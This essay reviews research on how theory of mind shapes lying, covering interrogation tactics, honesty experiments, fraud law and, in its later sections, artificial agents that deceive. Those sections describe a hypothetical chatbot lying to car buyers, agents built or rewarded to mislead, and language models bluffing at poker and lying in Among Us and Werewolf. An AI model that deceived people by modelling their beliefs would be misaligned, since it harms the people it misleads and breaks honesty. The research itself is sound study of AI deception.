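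The guide also advises investigators not to use the approach if they want to seem to know more than they do. If Ben asks Ann for details to check, he suggests that he doesn't already have the answers, which undermines the impression he tried to create by confronting her with the receipt.

### Does it matter whether liars think a machine can catch them?

Suspects also have beliefs about what an investigator can find out during the interview. Sip, Carmel and colleagues (2013), in *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, changed these beliefs with a fake lie detector. Nineteen people each stole a memory stick or a pair of earphones from one of two rooms, and could expect to keep it if the interrogator couldn't work out whether they had taken anything. The researchers then attached electrodes that measured nothing to the participants and questioned them in a brain scanner. The participants were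 told that the detector was on for half of each session and off for the other half.

The researchers analysed data from 17 of them, because one confessed within the first few questions and another fell asleep. Twelve of the 17 said they found it easier to lie when the detector was off. But they answered questions about the theft equally quickly whether they were lying or telling the truth, and whether they thought the detector was on or off.

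Some brain regions, including the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, were more active during lies than truths whether or not participants thought the detector was on. But activity around the right hippocampus, which is important for memory, was higher during lies only when they thought it was on. The left temporal pole was also more active during lies when they thought the detector was on, but it was more active during truths when they thought it was off.

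Sip and colleagues suggest that the temporal pole was more active because participants were trying to infer what the interrogator felt and believed. They may be right, but this region also helps process emotion, so fear of the machine could have affected its activity without any extra thought about the interrogator. The researchers didn't predict the reversal and couldn't explain it. They also didn't correct for the many places in the brain they compared, which makes chance findings more likely, especially with 17 people. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that belief in a lie detector changes how the brain produces lies, and it doesn't show that the belief makes those lies easier to catch.

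Eight participants reported using strategies such as controlling their breathing or silently repeating that they hadn't stolen anything. Three said they had delayed their truthful answers to confuse the interrogator, but their truthful answers were slightly faster than their lies. A suspect may therefore plan a sensible countermeasure but fail to carry it out.

### When the interviewer misjudges the suspect

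All these techniques depend on the interviewer being right about what the suspect believes. If Ann saw the neighbour watching as she parked, she knows Ben may have a witness. She can admit to the visit and say she was looking for a key. Her account would then match the evidence, and Ben may take that as a sign of innocence.

A suspect who knows about strategic use of evidence can do this deliberately. She reasons that Ben may want her to think he has no evidence, so she admits to anything he might prove and gives an innocent reason for it. But if he has no witness, she has placed herself at the scene. She still has to guess what he knows, though a guilty person with a good innocent explanation may take the risk.

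Interviewers can misjudge innocent suspects too. An innocent Ann may hide her visit because she was meeting someone in secret, or because the police didn't believe her the last time she told the truth. She may also have forgotten the visit. Contradicting the evidence is then a poor sign of guilt, and Ben again has to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. The evidence against innocent suspects was accurate in the experiments, but in a real investigation a witness may have seen somebody else's car, and an honest statement will then contradict the evidence.

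The suspects in Hartwig's experiments were also students accused of simple staged crimes, with only a few pieces of evidence against them. Real suspects differ psychologically from the general population. Some have been interviewed before and have much more to lose, so they may plan more carefully than a student who took money from a briefcase an hour earlier.

Interviewers who presume guilt are especially dangerous to innocent suspects. In a 2003 experiment by Saul Kassin and colleagues, interrogators who presumed guilt put more pressure on innocent suspects than on guilty ones. Strong evidence can encourage this presumption. In an earlier study, British police used an accusatory style more often when the evidence was strong, which is also when they would have gained most by withholding that evidence. Hartwig describes a man in New Jersey who spent nine years in prison for rape before a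 DNA test cleared him. He was convicted partly because investigators believed he had lied about where he was.

Asking about innocent explanations before revealing the evidence gives innocent suspects some protection, as long as the interviewer takes the answers seriously. Even so, the trained interviewers judged three of their 20 truth tellers to be lying. If they made errors at the same rates among 100 suspects, ten of them guilty, they would identify about nine liars and wrongly accuse about 14 innocent people. Investigators who find a contradiction would therefore need other evidence before treating the suspect as guilty.

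## How does thinking about other minds restrain dishonesty?

A suspect who lies to the police risks prison. Many other lies carry no such risk, yet people pass up most of what they could gain from them. Thinking about other people's minds may be part of the reason. Someone may tell the truth because she doesn't want others to think she is a liar, doesn't want to disappoint a person who trusts her, or expects that others would realize she had lied on purpose and punish her.

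### Lying when nobody can check

Economists often study honesty with a die. A participant rolls it in private, reports the number and usually earns more for a higher one. Nobody can tell whether she lied, but researchers can compare a group's reports with what a fair die would produce.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 studies that used dice, coins or similar draws, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On its scale, a group scores zero if it earns as much as honest people would and one if everybody claims the top prize. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes to as much as 50 dollars made little difference.

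With a six-sided die, people also reported the second-best number more than one time in six. Someone who cares only about money has no reason to tell this lie. People might tell it because they feel less guilty about a small lie, or because they think the top number would look suspicious.

A dislike of lying differs from a wish to appear honest because it depends only on what a player knows she rolled. To appear honest, she has to predict what somebody else will conclude from her report, including whether he will think she knew it was false. A sender in the marble game has to make the same kind of prediction, but here nobody can challenge her.

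### Is it the lie or the suspicion?

Abeler and colleagues separated the two motives by having students draw a chip worth £4 or £10 from an envelope. In one group, 10% of the chips were worth £10, and in the other, 60% were. The groups differed in size so that about 131 people in each were expected to draw a £4 chip. In the first group, 80 people reported £4, so about 39% of those who drew a £4 chip lied. In the second group, 43 people reported £4, so about 67% of those who drew one lied.

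People who drew £4 lied more often when more of the chips were worth £10. If a dislike of lying were all that held them back, the mix of chips shouldn't have mattered, because they all faced the same choice between the truth and the same lie. But a claim of £10 is much harder to believe when few chips are worth that much. Assuming that nobody with a £10 chip reported £4, about 77% of the people who claimed £10 were lying in the first group, which had fewer £10 chips, compared with 31% in the second.

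The researchers also found no evidence that people lie more when they think lying is common, although the experiment could have missed a small effect. They told two further groups different things about earlier participants, leading one group to think that 41% had claimed £10 and the other to think that 62% had. In the first group, 55% claimed £10 themselves, compared with 49% in the second.

In another test, a computer drew the chip, so the researchers could later see the true number. Participants sat wherever they liked, took their winnings in coins from an envelope on the desk, and left without meeting anyone. The researchers could tell that someone at a particular desk had lied, but not who. Even so, these participants claimed considerably less than those who drew a chip by hand, whose true number nobody else could see.

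Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, also compared numbers the experimenter could check with numbers he couldn't. More people told partial lies, claiming less than the maximum, when he couldn't check. This fits a wish to appear honest, because a modest claim can't hide a lie from an experimenter who knows the true number. That wish can't be the whole explanation, though, because about 40% of the liars in Abeler and colleagues' computer version claimed less than the maximum. This suggests that some people dislike big lies more than small ones even when both are equally visible.

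### The cost of looking like a liar

Abeler and colleagues compared a wide range of explanations with all these results. Only two survived, and both combine a dislike of lying with a wish to appear honest. A simple version of one gives the value of reporting *r* as:

value of *r* = *r* − *c* × (1 if *r* is a lie, 0 if it is true) − θ × Λ(*r*)

The first *r* after the equals sign is the money, *c* is the amount subtracted for telling any lie, Λ(*r*) is the share of people reporting *r* who are lying, and θ is how much the person minds that suspicion. For a die that pays from 1 to 6, the researchers set *c* at 3 and assumed that θ is spread evenly across people from 0 to 12. The model then predicts that about 37% of reported sixes and 15% of reported fives are lies, and that nobody falsely reports a number below five.

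The table shows what three people who have each rolled a one would get from three possible reports.

| How much she minds suspicion (θ) | Says one | Says five | Says six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.7 |

The first person claims a six, the second claims a five and the third tells the truth. All three dislike lying equally and differ only in how much they mind looking like liars.

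Suspicion also falls on honest people. Someone with a θ of 6 who really rolls a six loses 2.2 because so many others falsely claim sixes. When only one chip in ten is worth the top prize, the model has an equilibrium in which most people who draw one report the lower prize to avoid looking dishonest.

*Lies in Disguise* (Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg, 2018) makes the slightly different assumption that people care how much others think they cheated. A claim of six then looks worse partly because it could hide a bigger lie. This assumption also fits the typical mixture of honest reports, partial lies and maximal lies, so the die results alone don't show exactly which belief people care about.

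### Whose opinion matters?

A person might mainly want to seem honest to herself rather than to others. Bašić and Quercia (2020) compared these two motives in *The Influence of Self and Social Image Concerns on Lying*. Participants rolled a die inside a cup and reported the result on a computer. Some saw live video of their own face on the screen. Others saw another participant, who watched them and could see their report but not the die. A control group saw a recording of a newsreader.

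Honest reports would have averaged 3.5. The control group averaged 4.70, participants who saw themselves averaged 4.62, and those being watched by another person averaged 4.34. Being watched therefore reduced overreporting by about 30%, even though the observer couldn't tell who was lying. The statistical evidence was modest and weakened when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. But in a second experiment, people reporting a die roll on a video call also lied less when their screen showed the experimenter than when it showed their own face.

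These results don't rule out conscience as a restraint on dishonesty. Seeing their own faces made participants only slightly more focused on themselves in a later test, where 46% of their answers were about themselves, compared with 43% in the control group. A stronger reminder of themselves might have changed their reports.

There is surprisingly weak evidence that anonymity makes people lie more, although we would expect it to if people care what others think of them. *Observability and lying* (Fries, Gneezy and colleagues, 2021) found that people cheated less when the experimenter could observe the draw, but making the reports more anonymous did not change the average report. In a separate deception game watched by a third player, senders lied just as often when that player learned who they were. Hiding the truth seems to increase lying more than hiding people's names does. Perhaps people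 dislike the thought of someone recognising a lie, even if that person can't tell who told it.

People can also avoid feeling dishonest by finding an excuse. Shaul Shalvi and colleagues found in 2011 that people who rolled a die several times, but had to report the first roll, reported higher numbers than people who rolled only once. Someone who rolls a two and then a five can tell herself that the five nearly counted. In most die experiments, it is fairly obvious to liars that they are lying, but someone claiming business expenses has more room for interpretation. But Top and colleagues cite evidence that some people lie whatever happens, while others tell the truth whatever the payoff.

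### Does a liar care what the victim expects?

In most die experiments, the money comes from the researchers. In a 2005 experiment by Uri Gneezy, lies could cost another participant money, and people took that harm into account. A sender told a receiver which of two options would pay the receiver more. When a successful lie would gain the sender one dollar, 36% of senders lied if it would cost the receiver one dollar, but only 17% lied if it would cost the receiver ten.

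These senders may have cared about the receiver's loss without thinking about her beliefs. The theory of guilt aversion claims more specifically that people feel guilty about giving others less than those others expected. Such a person needs theory of mind to know when she would be letting someone down. Economists call her belief about the other person's expectation a "second-order belief", but a thought such as "he expects me to share" needs only first-order theory of mind by the count used for the coin game.

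Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested the theory in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). In their game, one player, Ben, can keep a safe $5 or trust another player, Ann. If he trusts her, she can take $14 and leave him nothing, or take $10 and give him a five-in-six chance of $12. If Ben gets nothing, he can't be sure that Ann cheated him, because he may get nothing even when she is generous.

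When players in Ann's position could send a message beforehand, 67% chose the generous option, compared with 44% when they couldn't. Many promised to be generous. Players were also more likely to be generous if they thought their partner expected it, as guilt aversion predicts.

However, the belief may not have caused the generosity, since generous people may simply assume that others expect generosity. To avoid this problem, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2010) asked players what they expected and told their partners the answers. The partners' generosity was almost unrelated to those expectations.

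People may also keep promises because they care more about keeping their own word than about what the other person expects. In a 2008 experiment, Christoph Vanberg let players exchange promises and then gave some of them new partners, so a player could face someone who had received a promise from somebody else. Players thought these new partners expected as much as their original partners did, but treated them less generously than their original partners.

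Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) defended a narrower version of guilt aversion. They used a random device to change how much a partner could expect without changing the promise. People who had made a promise were more generous when they thought their partner expected more. Together, these experiments suggest that people act on others' expectations mainly when they have helped to create them. That could matter a great deal for lying, because liars also create the expectations they disappoint.

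Some findings fit less well with the idea that concern for the victim restrains lying. Abeler and colleagues found nearly a dozen studies in which dishonest reports took money from another participant, and people lied roughly as much in these as when the researchers paid. A model based on guilt aversion also failed their tests, though those tests had no victim who could lose money.

Guilt also does little to protect people who don't expect much honesty. A seller who thinks every buyer assumes he is exaggerating can exaggerate without expecting to disappoint anyone. He has a motive to believe this, and the buyer may never get a chance to correct him.

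### A lie or a mistake?

People who find out that a statement was false still have to decide how to react. As in the coin game, they have to judge what the speaker believed, because a mistake doesn't deserve the same blame as a lie.

People judge other kinds of harm in a similar way. In experiments by Liane Young, Rebecca Saxe and colleagues, participants read about a woman who puts white powder in a friend's coffee. They judged her more harshly if she mistook sugar for poison and her friend lived than if she mistook poison for sugar and her friend died.

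To find out whether people punish dishonesty itself, researchers have to separate it from the harm it does. Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness did this in 2003 with a game in which one player announced his intended move before making it. The other player could then pay to punish him. Players punished the same unfavourable move more often when it followed a false announcement.

Punishers often have to give something up, as the simulated receiver did when it refused every further offer from a deceiver, so a victim may decide that punishment isn't worth the trouble. Yohsuke Ohtsubo and colleagues reported in *Dishonesty Invites Costly Third-Party Punishment* (2010) that people will also pay to punish dishonesty when they aren't the victims. A liar who thinks ahead therefore has to consider how bystanders, as well as the victim, will judge her behaviour.

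The law of fraud explicitly distinguishes lies from mistakes. In the English case *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company told investors that the company had the right to use steam power. The company still needed a government board's consent, which the directors assumed it would get, but the board largely refused. The company failed, and an investor sued the directors for deceit.

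The House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. The directors had honestly believed what they wrote, so they had not committed fraud, even if they had been careless. An investor who sues for deceit must also show that the speaker meant him to act on the statement and that he did so.

This standard covers more than lying. Someone who tells a buyer that a horse is healthy without having looked at it may have no opinion about its health. She doesn't believe her statement is false, so it isn't a lie in the usual sense, but a court could still find it fraudulent. Including recklessness makes it harder for people to escape blame by choosing not to find out the truth. A court has to infer what a speaker believed from evidence such as the documents she had seen. The Lords accepted that a lack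 of reasonable grounds for a belief can be evidence that the speaker didn't hold it.

But judging people by their intentions gives them a reason to hide those intentions. Oey and colleagues cite research on why people offer bribes indirectly when they don't know how the listener will react. A driver who asks a police officer whether they can "sort this out here" can later say he only meant to pay the fine. An honest officer may be almost certain the driver was offering a bribe and still be unable to prove it.

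### Do vigilant listeners keep speakers honest?

Blame and punishment can deter liars only if people sometimes notice lies. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues argue that humans have mental abilities for avoiding misinformation from others. Listeners judge whether a speaker is competent and means well, and they check whether what she says fits what they already believe. Judging whether she means well takes theory of mind, though checking whether her claim is plausible may not.

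Sperber and colleagues think people are vigilant without being constantly suspicious. They compare this to walking down a busy street, where people trust each other not to collide but stay alert enough to step aside. In their view, communication would break down without vigilance, because speakers would exploit listeners who believed everything, and listeners would eventually stop listening.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian disputed this in 2013. He pointed out that people are poor at detecting lies, and argued that communication is reliable mostly because speakers are honest and only slightly because listeners are vigilant. Truth-default theory also suggests that people are vigilant less often than Sperber and colleagues imply.

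In his reply, *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant*, Sperber argues that vigilance deters lying. If speakers expect listeners to check their claims and remember who misled them, they will tell fewer lies, and listeners will have fewer to catch. Poor performance at spotting lies in videos of strangers is then weak evidence against vigilance, because the viewers can't check the facts and know nothing about the speaker's past.

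Rare lies and rare accusations would fit either account, and the die experiments give some support to both. People are mostly honest even when no listener could catch them, as Michaelian would expect. But they also lie less when a claim would look suspicious, which makes sense if they have learned to anticipate vigilant listeners. Oey and colleagues describe more direct evidence of deterrence from experiments in which senders facing suspicious receivers chose to be uninformative rather than misleading.

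Vigilance is least useful against people who, like some speakers in Bond and DePaulo's analysis, seem honest even when they are lying. Such a person can expect listeners to believe her, so she has less reason to fear being thought a liar. Her victims may learn the truth later from records or other people, but that deters her only if she expects to deal with them again, or with anyone they might warn.

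## Do artificial agents deceive by modelling what others believe?

Suppose a car dealer's chatbot tells a buyer that a used car has had one owner when it has had three. The chatbot may have said this only because most of the advertisements it learned from described cars with one owner. In that case it made a false statement, much as Ann did when she forgot which box held the coin.

Perhaps the dealer trained the chatbot by rewarding it for every sale, and it sold more cars when it said "one owner". In that case, it learned a deceptive strategy because the strategy led to more rewards. It may have done so without any model of why the words work, like a child who has found that pointing to the empty cup wins the candy.

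The chatbot may instead plan the deception from a model of the buyer's beliefs. It infers that she hasn't seen the ownership records and thinks cars with one owner are more reliable, and it chooses its words to exploit both.

The buyer is equally misled in each case. But a learned strategy may stop working when circumstances change, while a chatbot that models the buyer's beliefs can invent a new lie tailored to her.

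### Changing only what the target believes

As with children's lies, we can tell a learned strategy from a plan by changing only what the target believes and seeing whether the deception changes. Suppose the buyer mentions that she has read the ownership records. A chatbot that has merely learned to say "one owner" will probably say it anyway. One that plans from her beliefs should drop the claim and mislead her about something the records don't cover, such as an accident.

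The second marble experiment used a similar test on people. We can apply this test to a program without first deciding whether programs really have beliefs or intentions.

For this test to work, the chatbot must have a way to find out what the buyer knows. Otherwise, we can't conclude anything from its failure to adapt. The situation should also be new to the chatbot, because it could otherwise apply a learned rule for buyers who have read the records. If the informed buyer asks sharper questions, the chatbot may be responding to her questions rather than her beliefs.

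### Agents with a built-in model of the target

Some researchers have written the target's beliefs into the program, which makes it easy to see how the program chooses a lie. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes one such agent. Sarkadi summarises it in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020). The agent has a belief-desire-intention architecture, so it keeps explicit records of what it believes, wants and has decided to do, and it also records what it thinks its target believes.

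The project began with a simulated car dealer that deceives a customer to sell a particular car. Suppose such an agent believes that the car is unsafe and that the buyer considers any car with new brakes safe. It could look for a statement that, added to her existing beliefs, would lead her to conclude that the car is safe, such as "It has new brakes." If the agent believed instead that she judged safety by a car's age, the same search would produce a different statement.

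The 2019 agent also estimates whether a deception will succeed, based on how much the target trusts it, how certain it is about the target's beliefs, and how well it communicates. When Sarkadi and colleagues evaluated the model, they found that very sceptical agents were prone to what they call unintended deception, in which a speaker gives the listener a false belief without trying to deceive anyone.

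Agents of this kind pass the test because their designers built them to. They are useful for working out what belief-based deception requires, but their success doesn't show that an agent could develop the ability by itself or could infer what a real person believes.

Dias, Aylett and Paiva (2013) asked how many levels of theory of mind an agent needs to deceive others. They built agents for a deception game meant to teach children about other cultures. Their results were consistent with two levels supporting deception better than one.

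### A reward for misleading others

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) let agents learn to deceive by trial and error, but used a model of beliefs to reward them. In the main version of their game, four blue players try to drag a general to the edge of a map, one red player tries to find and shoot him, and one green player collects wood. The blue and green players can't see which team anyone else is on. Players can't talk, so they reveal or hide their roles only through how they move and shoot.

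Suppose the red player sees the general to the east while a blue player is watching. If blue knows red can see the general, shooting east reveals that the player is red, but otherwise the shot may look harmless. Red therefore has to consider what blue thinks red can see, which is second-order reasoning. Aitchison and colleagues stopped at second order because de Weerd and colleagues had found that deeper reasoning added little.

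The researchers measured how much an action *a* would reveal with this ratio:

ρ = π_red(a) / Σ_z [π_z(a) × P(z)]

Here π_z(a) is red's estimate of the probability blue assigns to a player on team *z* taking action *a*, given what blue thinks red can see. P(z) is red's estimate of the probability blue assigns to red being on team *z*. If ρ is above 1, the action makes blue more confident that red is on the red team. The agent earns a bonus of −log ρ, which rewards misleading actions and penalizes revealing ones.

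The table gives an example with invented action probabilities. Blue starts out believing there is a 20% chance that the player is red, a 20% chance of green and a 60% chance of blue, which matches the mix of the other five players.

| Red's action | Likely for red | Likely for green | Likely for blue | ρ | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots east; blue knows red can see the general | 50% | 5% | 5% | 3.6 | −1.27 |
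| Shoots east; blue doesn't know this | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Walks to a tree | 10% | 60% | 10% | 0.5 | +0.69 |

Red fires the same shot in the first two rows, and the bonus differs only because blue's beliefs differ. The reward therefore has the property that the test is designed to detect.

The trained agent may not model what others believe. After training, Aitchison and colleagues removed the part of the program that predicts other players' beliefs, and the rest chose actions based on what the agent itself had seen. The agent might have learned to keep track of what nearby players could see, or just to stay near trees when other players were nearby. The researchers didn't vary blue's beliefs alone during play, so their results fit either explanation.

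The bonus seems to have made red players harder to identify. Blue players assigned an average probability of 62% to players' true teams when red had trained with the bonus and 71% when it hadn't, though the margins of error overlapped. Red still usually lost, but its average score rose from −8.7 to −7.2 on a scale from −10 to 10.

The green player learned to hide its role without any bonus for doing so. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that it learned this deception because it needed a disguise to survive after red players started posing as green and blue players became hostile to green ones. The red players, by contrast, learned to deceive only when the researchers rewarded them for it.

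### Language models and familiar stories

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous amount of human writing, which includes many stories about lies. Its developers do not write a list of the target's beliefs into it.

In 2024, Thilo Hagendorff reported that some larger language models, such as GPT-4, could carry out deception strategies. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe one of his scenarios, in which a burglar asks an agent where to find something valuable. A model that recommends sending him to the wrong room may have worked out what he will believe, or it may have continued the story the way such stories usually go. This early finding does not show how the models arrived at their lies.

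One way to separate the explanations would be to add that the burglar has already seen the object through the window. Lying about where it is would then be pointless, although the story would still look like one that calls for a lie.

In 2023, Tomer Ullman made small changes to false-belief tasks. In one standard task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original task but often failed the altered one, answering that the person still believed the bag contained chocolate.

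In a 2025 reply, Pi and colleagues argued that many of these mistakes came from a poor grasp of the physical world. The models had failed to infer that someone looking at a transparent bag can see what is in it. When the researchers stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared.

The reply suggests that the models could use information about what a person had seen if they were given it. But a liar is rarely given it. An agent that can't work out that the burglar has seen the object will tell him a useless lie, even if it then reasons well about beliefs.

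Rewording also caused failures on second-order tasks, which concern what one character thinks another believes. Keller and Eisenmann report that when van Duijn and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other large models in 2023, the models passed the original version of a story but sometimes failed variations on it. These models are now several years old.

### When a nested question needs only one fact

You, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Belief Nesting* that many questions about nested beliefs, such as what Ann thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks, are easier than they look. A model that answers them correctly may therefore not be following several minds at once, so asking these harder questions may not solve the problem.

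Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla stand together and watch someone put a coin in the left box. Where does Ann think Ben thinks Carla thinks the coin is? The question is third-order, but anyone who remembers where the coin went can answer it.

Now suppose that Ann and Ben watch the coin go into the left box, Ben leaves, and Ann moves it to the right. Ben's earlier view of the coin determines what Ann thinks he believes, and the later move determines what she believes herself. You et al. define a question's effective order as the number of separate events that determine its layers. Here, the question "Where does Ann think Ben thinks the coin is?" has an effective order of two. When all three people watched together, even the third-order question had an effective order of one.

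The researchers checked the deepest questions in three existing tests. The effective order matched the apparent order in 36.2% of these questions in ToMi, 6.6% in ExploreToM and 2.5% in Hi-ToM. In 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, a model could get the right answer by answering a shallower question or by giving the object's real final location.

You et al. then wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer depended on a different event. The table shows how often four recent models were right when they answered straight away.

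| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

The second-order scores matter most for deception. A suspect planning what to tell the police needs to know what they believe, and sometimes what they believe about her, but hardly any lies depend on a fourth layer of belief. Three of the four models got fewer than half of the second-order questions right.

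When the models could reason before answering, their average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 60.5% on fourth-order questions and from 21.9% to 57.9% on fifth-order questions. The low scores in the table therefore reflect only their immediate answers. In a small pilot, people who couldn't reread the stories also did poorly, getting about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions right.

When models answered incorrectly, they often gave the answer that would have been correct for a lower-order question. In the two smaller models that the researchers examined more closely, this accounted for 75% of Gemma 4 31B's errors on fourth-order questions and half of Qwen3-32B's. Five-year-olds who fail second-order questions make a similar mistake.

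To try to fix this, You and colleagues had the models list only who had seen or heard what, and who knew about it. An ordinary program then worked out the nested beliefs from the list. With reasoning switched on, this raised the four recent models' average to 83.2% at fourth order and 85.8% at fifth. When they gave the program correct lists for a subset of 90 questions, it answered every one correctly. The models therefore struggled mainly with recording each person's point of view, the same step that caused trouble with the transparent bag.

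Even a perfect score on questions about stories wouldn't show that a model uses other people's beliefs to decide what to say. Games are a better test of this, as they are with people.

### Poker players that keep notes

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic, play poker against each other in 20 sessions of up to 100 hands. The agents could keep notes between hands in half of the sessions. They received advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without.

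Agents that kept notes soon described their opponents as, for example, aggressive or tight. By about the eighth to fifteenth hand, they were predicting what an opponent would do in particular situations. Many later wrote about how opponents saw them, as in "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through".

Lin and Hou separated simple bluffs from bluffs based on a prediction that a particular opponent would fold.

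| What the agents had | Hands with a simple bluff | Hands with a bluff based on an opponent model |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and advice | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Notes only | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| Advice only | 14.0% | 0% |
| Neither | 19.8% | 0% |

Lin and Hou conclude that persistent memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour that resembles theory of mind, but their design doesn't support this. They measured the agents' opponent models by grading the agents' notes, and they had forbidden the agents without persistent memory to write any. Those agents would have scored zero whatever they had worked out about their opponents. The ban may also explain why they scored zero for bluffs based on an opponent model. Lin and Hou acknowledge the difference in instructions and suggest adding a group that reflects on its opponents but can't keep what it writes.

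They also say that the behaviour emerged without prompting, but the instructions for agents without strategy advice told them to track their opponents.

The notes would matter more if they changed how the agents played, and the evidence for that is mixed. After first labelling an opponent, agents changed their play against that opponent about twice as much as agents without notes did at arbitrary points, but one of the researchers' tests found no significant effect. The labels were right about the direction of an opponent's behaviour 55% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, but agents used stronger descriptions for opponents whose play was more unusual.

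Most of the notes also concern behaviour rather than belief. One agent wrote that an opponent called Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn" (the fourth shared card), and then bluffed him out of a hand. As in the coin game, a player can exploit a habit like this without considering what the opponent believes. The notes about how opponents saw the agent do concern beliefs, but Lin and Hou didn't test whether an agent bluffed differently when only its opponent's view of it changed, so learned patterns of play explain the bluffs equally well.

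### Impostors who stay vague

In the video game Among Us, crewmates carry out tasks while hidden impostors kill them. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss whom they suspect and vote on whether to eject anyone. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version, each with four to eight players, all controlled by Meta's Llama 3.2.

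The researchers used another language model, Gemini, to classify misleading statements. It labelled 91.2% of them as equivocation, or vague or noncommittal language, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened". Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods and 0.7% concealed something relevant, and Gemini couldn't classify the rest.

Equivocation was the most common category for both impostors and crewmates. An impostor who understood what others knew might choose to be vague because a vague alibi is hard to disprove, but crewmates had no murders to hide. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that the models may equivocate because of their training, since developers penalise clear falsehoods more than hedging.

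Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which the researchers interpret as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections also tend to have more meetings, which give players more chances to speak. No type of deception reliably predicted who won.

These results don't meet the test, because the researchers didn't compare what impostors said when witnesses had seen different things. The game could provide that comparison. An impostor should avoid saying he was in the medical bay if he knows a crewmate was there and didn't see him. But so few statements were outright falsehoods that Llama's games may contain few alibis to check.

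### A player who wants to look guilty

In Werewolf, villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves and vote them out. They can do well just by voting for whoever looks most suspicious, without asking what anyone wants or believes. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) made this rule unreliable by adding a Jester, who wins only if the others vote him out. If they do, the villagers and werewolves both lose.

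Each game had six villagers, a doctor on their side, two werewolves and a Jester, with one language model playing all ten roles. Mittal ran 20 games with each of three models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The Jester won 55% of the 60 games, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%.

Each werewolf knows who the other is, so they know that any other suspicious player is either the Jester or a wrongly accused villager. They also have no reason to risk voting out the Jester, and their instructions warned them about it. Yet GPT-4.1's werewolves helped vote him out on the first day in 60% to 70% of games. They seem to have voted for the most suspicious player without considering what that player wanted.

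Mittal also ran 11 games without a Jester, using GPT-4.1, and the villagers won them all. They won only 35% of comparable games with a Jester. Mittal attributes this drop to a failure to reason about other players' goals. That is probably part of the explanation, but the Jester also made the game harder. When DeepSeek-V3.1 read the transcripts and guessed the players' roles, it identified the Jester 25% of the time, no better than chance. If nothing in the conversation distinguished the Jester from a werewolf, the villagers might have struggled however well they reasoned.

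This experiment changed a player's goal rather than anyone's beliefs, so it is similar to the test but not the same. Still, an agent that plans from a model of other minds should respond to either change, and most of these agents didn't respond to the change in goal. Each model also tended to mislead in the same way in every role. According to the models' own labels, GPT-4.1 mostly distorted facts or misrepresented its role and intentions, DeepSeek made things up, and Llama changed the subject. A model that chose its deceptions to suit the listener would probably vary them more.

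The best evidence for planning comes from the Jesters. In half the games, the model playing the Jester could read lessons it had written after earlier games. Some of DeepSeek's lessons were about how to look like a werewolf without looking like a villager, which requires thinking about how others will interpret an action. Its Jester won seven games out of ten with these lessons and three out of ten without them.

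A difference that large could easily arise by chance with so few games. Mittal links DeepSeek's improvement to the depth of its lessons, but GPT-4.1's results cast doubt on this. Few of GPT-4.1's lessons made the same distinction, and its Jester gained nothing from them in the main experiment, but in a larger experiment that shuffled the roles between games, its success rate rose from 63% to 93%.

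### How to run the missing test

Researchers could test language models more directly by stopping an Among Us game just after a body is found in the electrical room and asking the impostor for an alibi. In one version, the impostor knows that a crewmate in the room watched him leave. In the other, she was there but asleep. He speaks first, so he can't get clues from what she says.

An impostor with a learned habit would give the same alibi whether the crewmate was awake or asleep, or change it whenever anyone had been nearby. An impostor who plans from the crewmate's beliefs should admit to being in the room if she was awake, and invent an innocent reason for being there. If she was asleep, he can claim to have been somewhere else. The researchers would need to repeat the test in unfamiliar settings, such as a theft at an archaeological dig, to make it less likely that the model had learned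 the right response from similar games.

If the agents kept notes, as the poker players did, the researchers could also change just the line about what the crewmate saw. If the alibi changed too, the agent would be using the note to form its lie. If the alibi stayed the same, the agent might be writing about other minds without using what it wrote.

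## Do models of others' beliefs help artificial deceivers or artificial detectors more?

In the game Among Us, an impostor who knows what a crewmate saw can tell her a more convincing lie, and a crewmate who works out what the impostor wants her to believe can detect the lie. It isn't clear whether today's language models lie by tracking what others believe, but developers could train or prompt them to do so.

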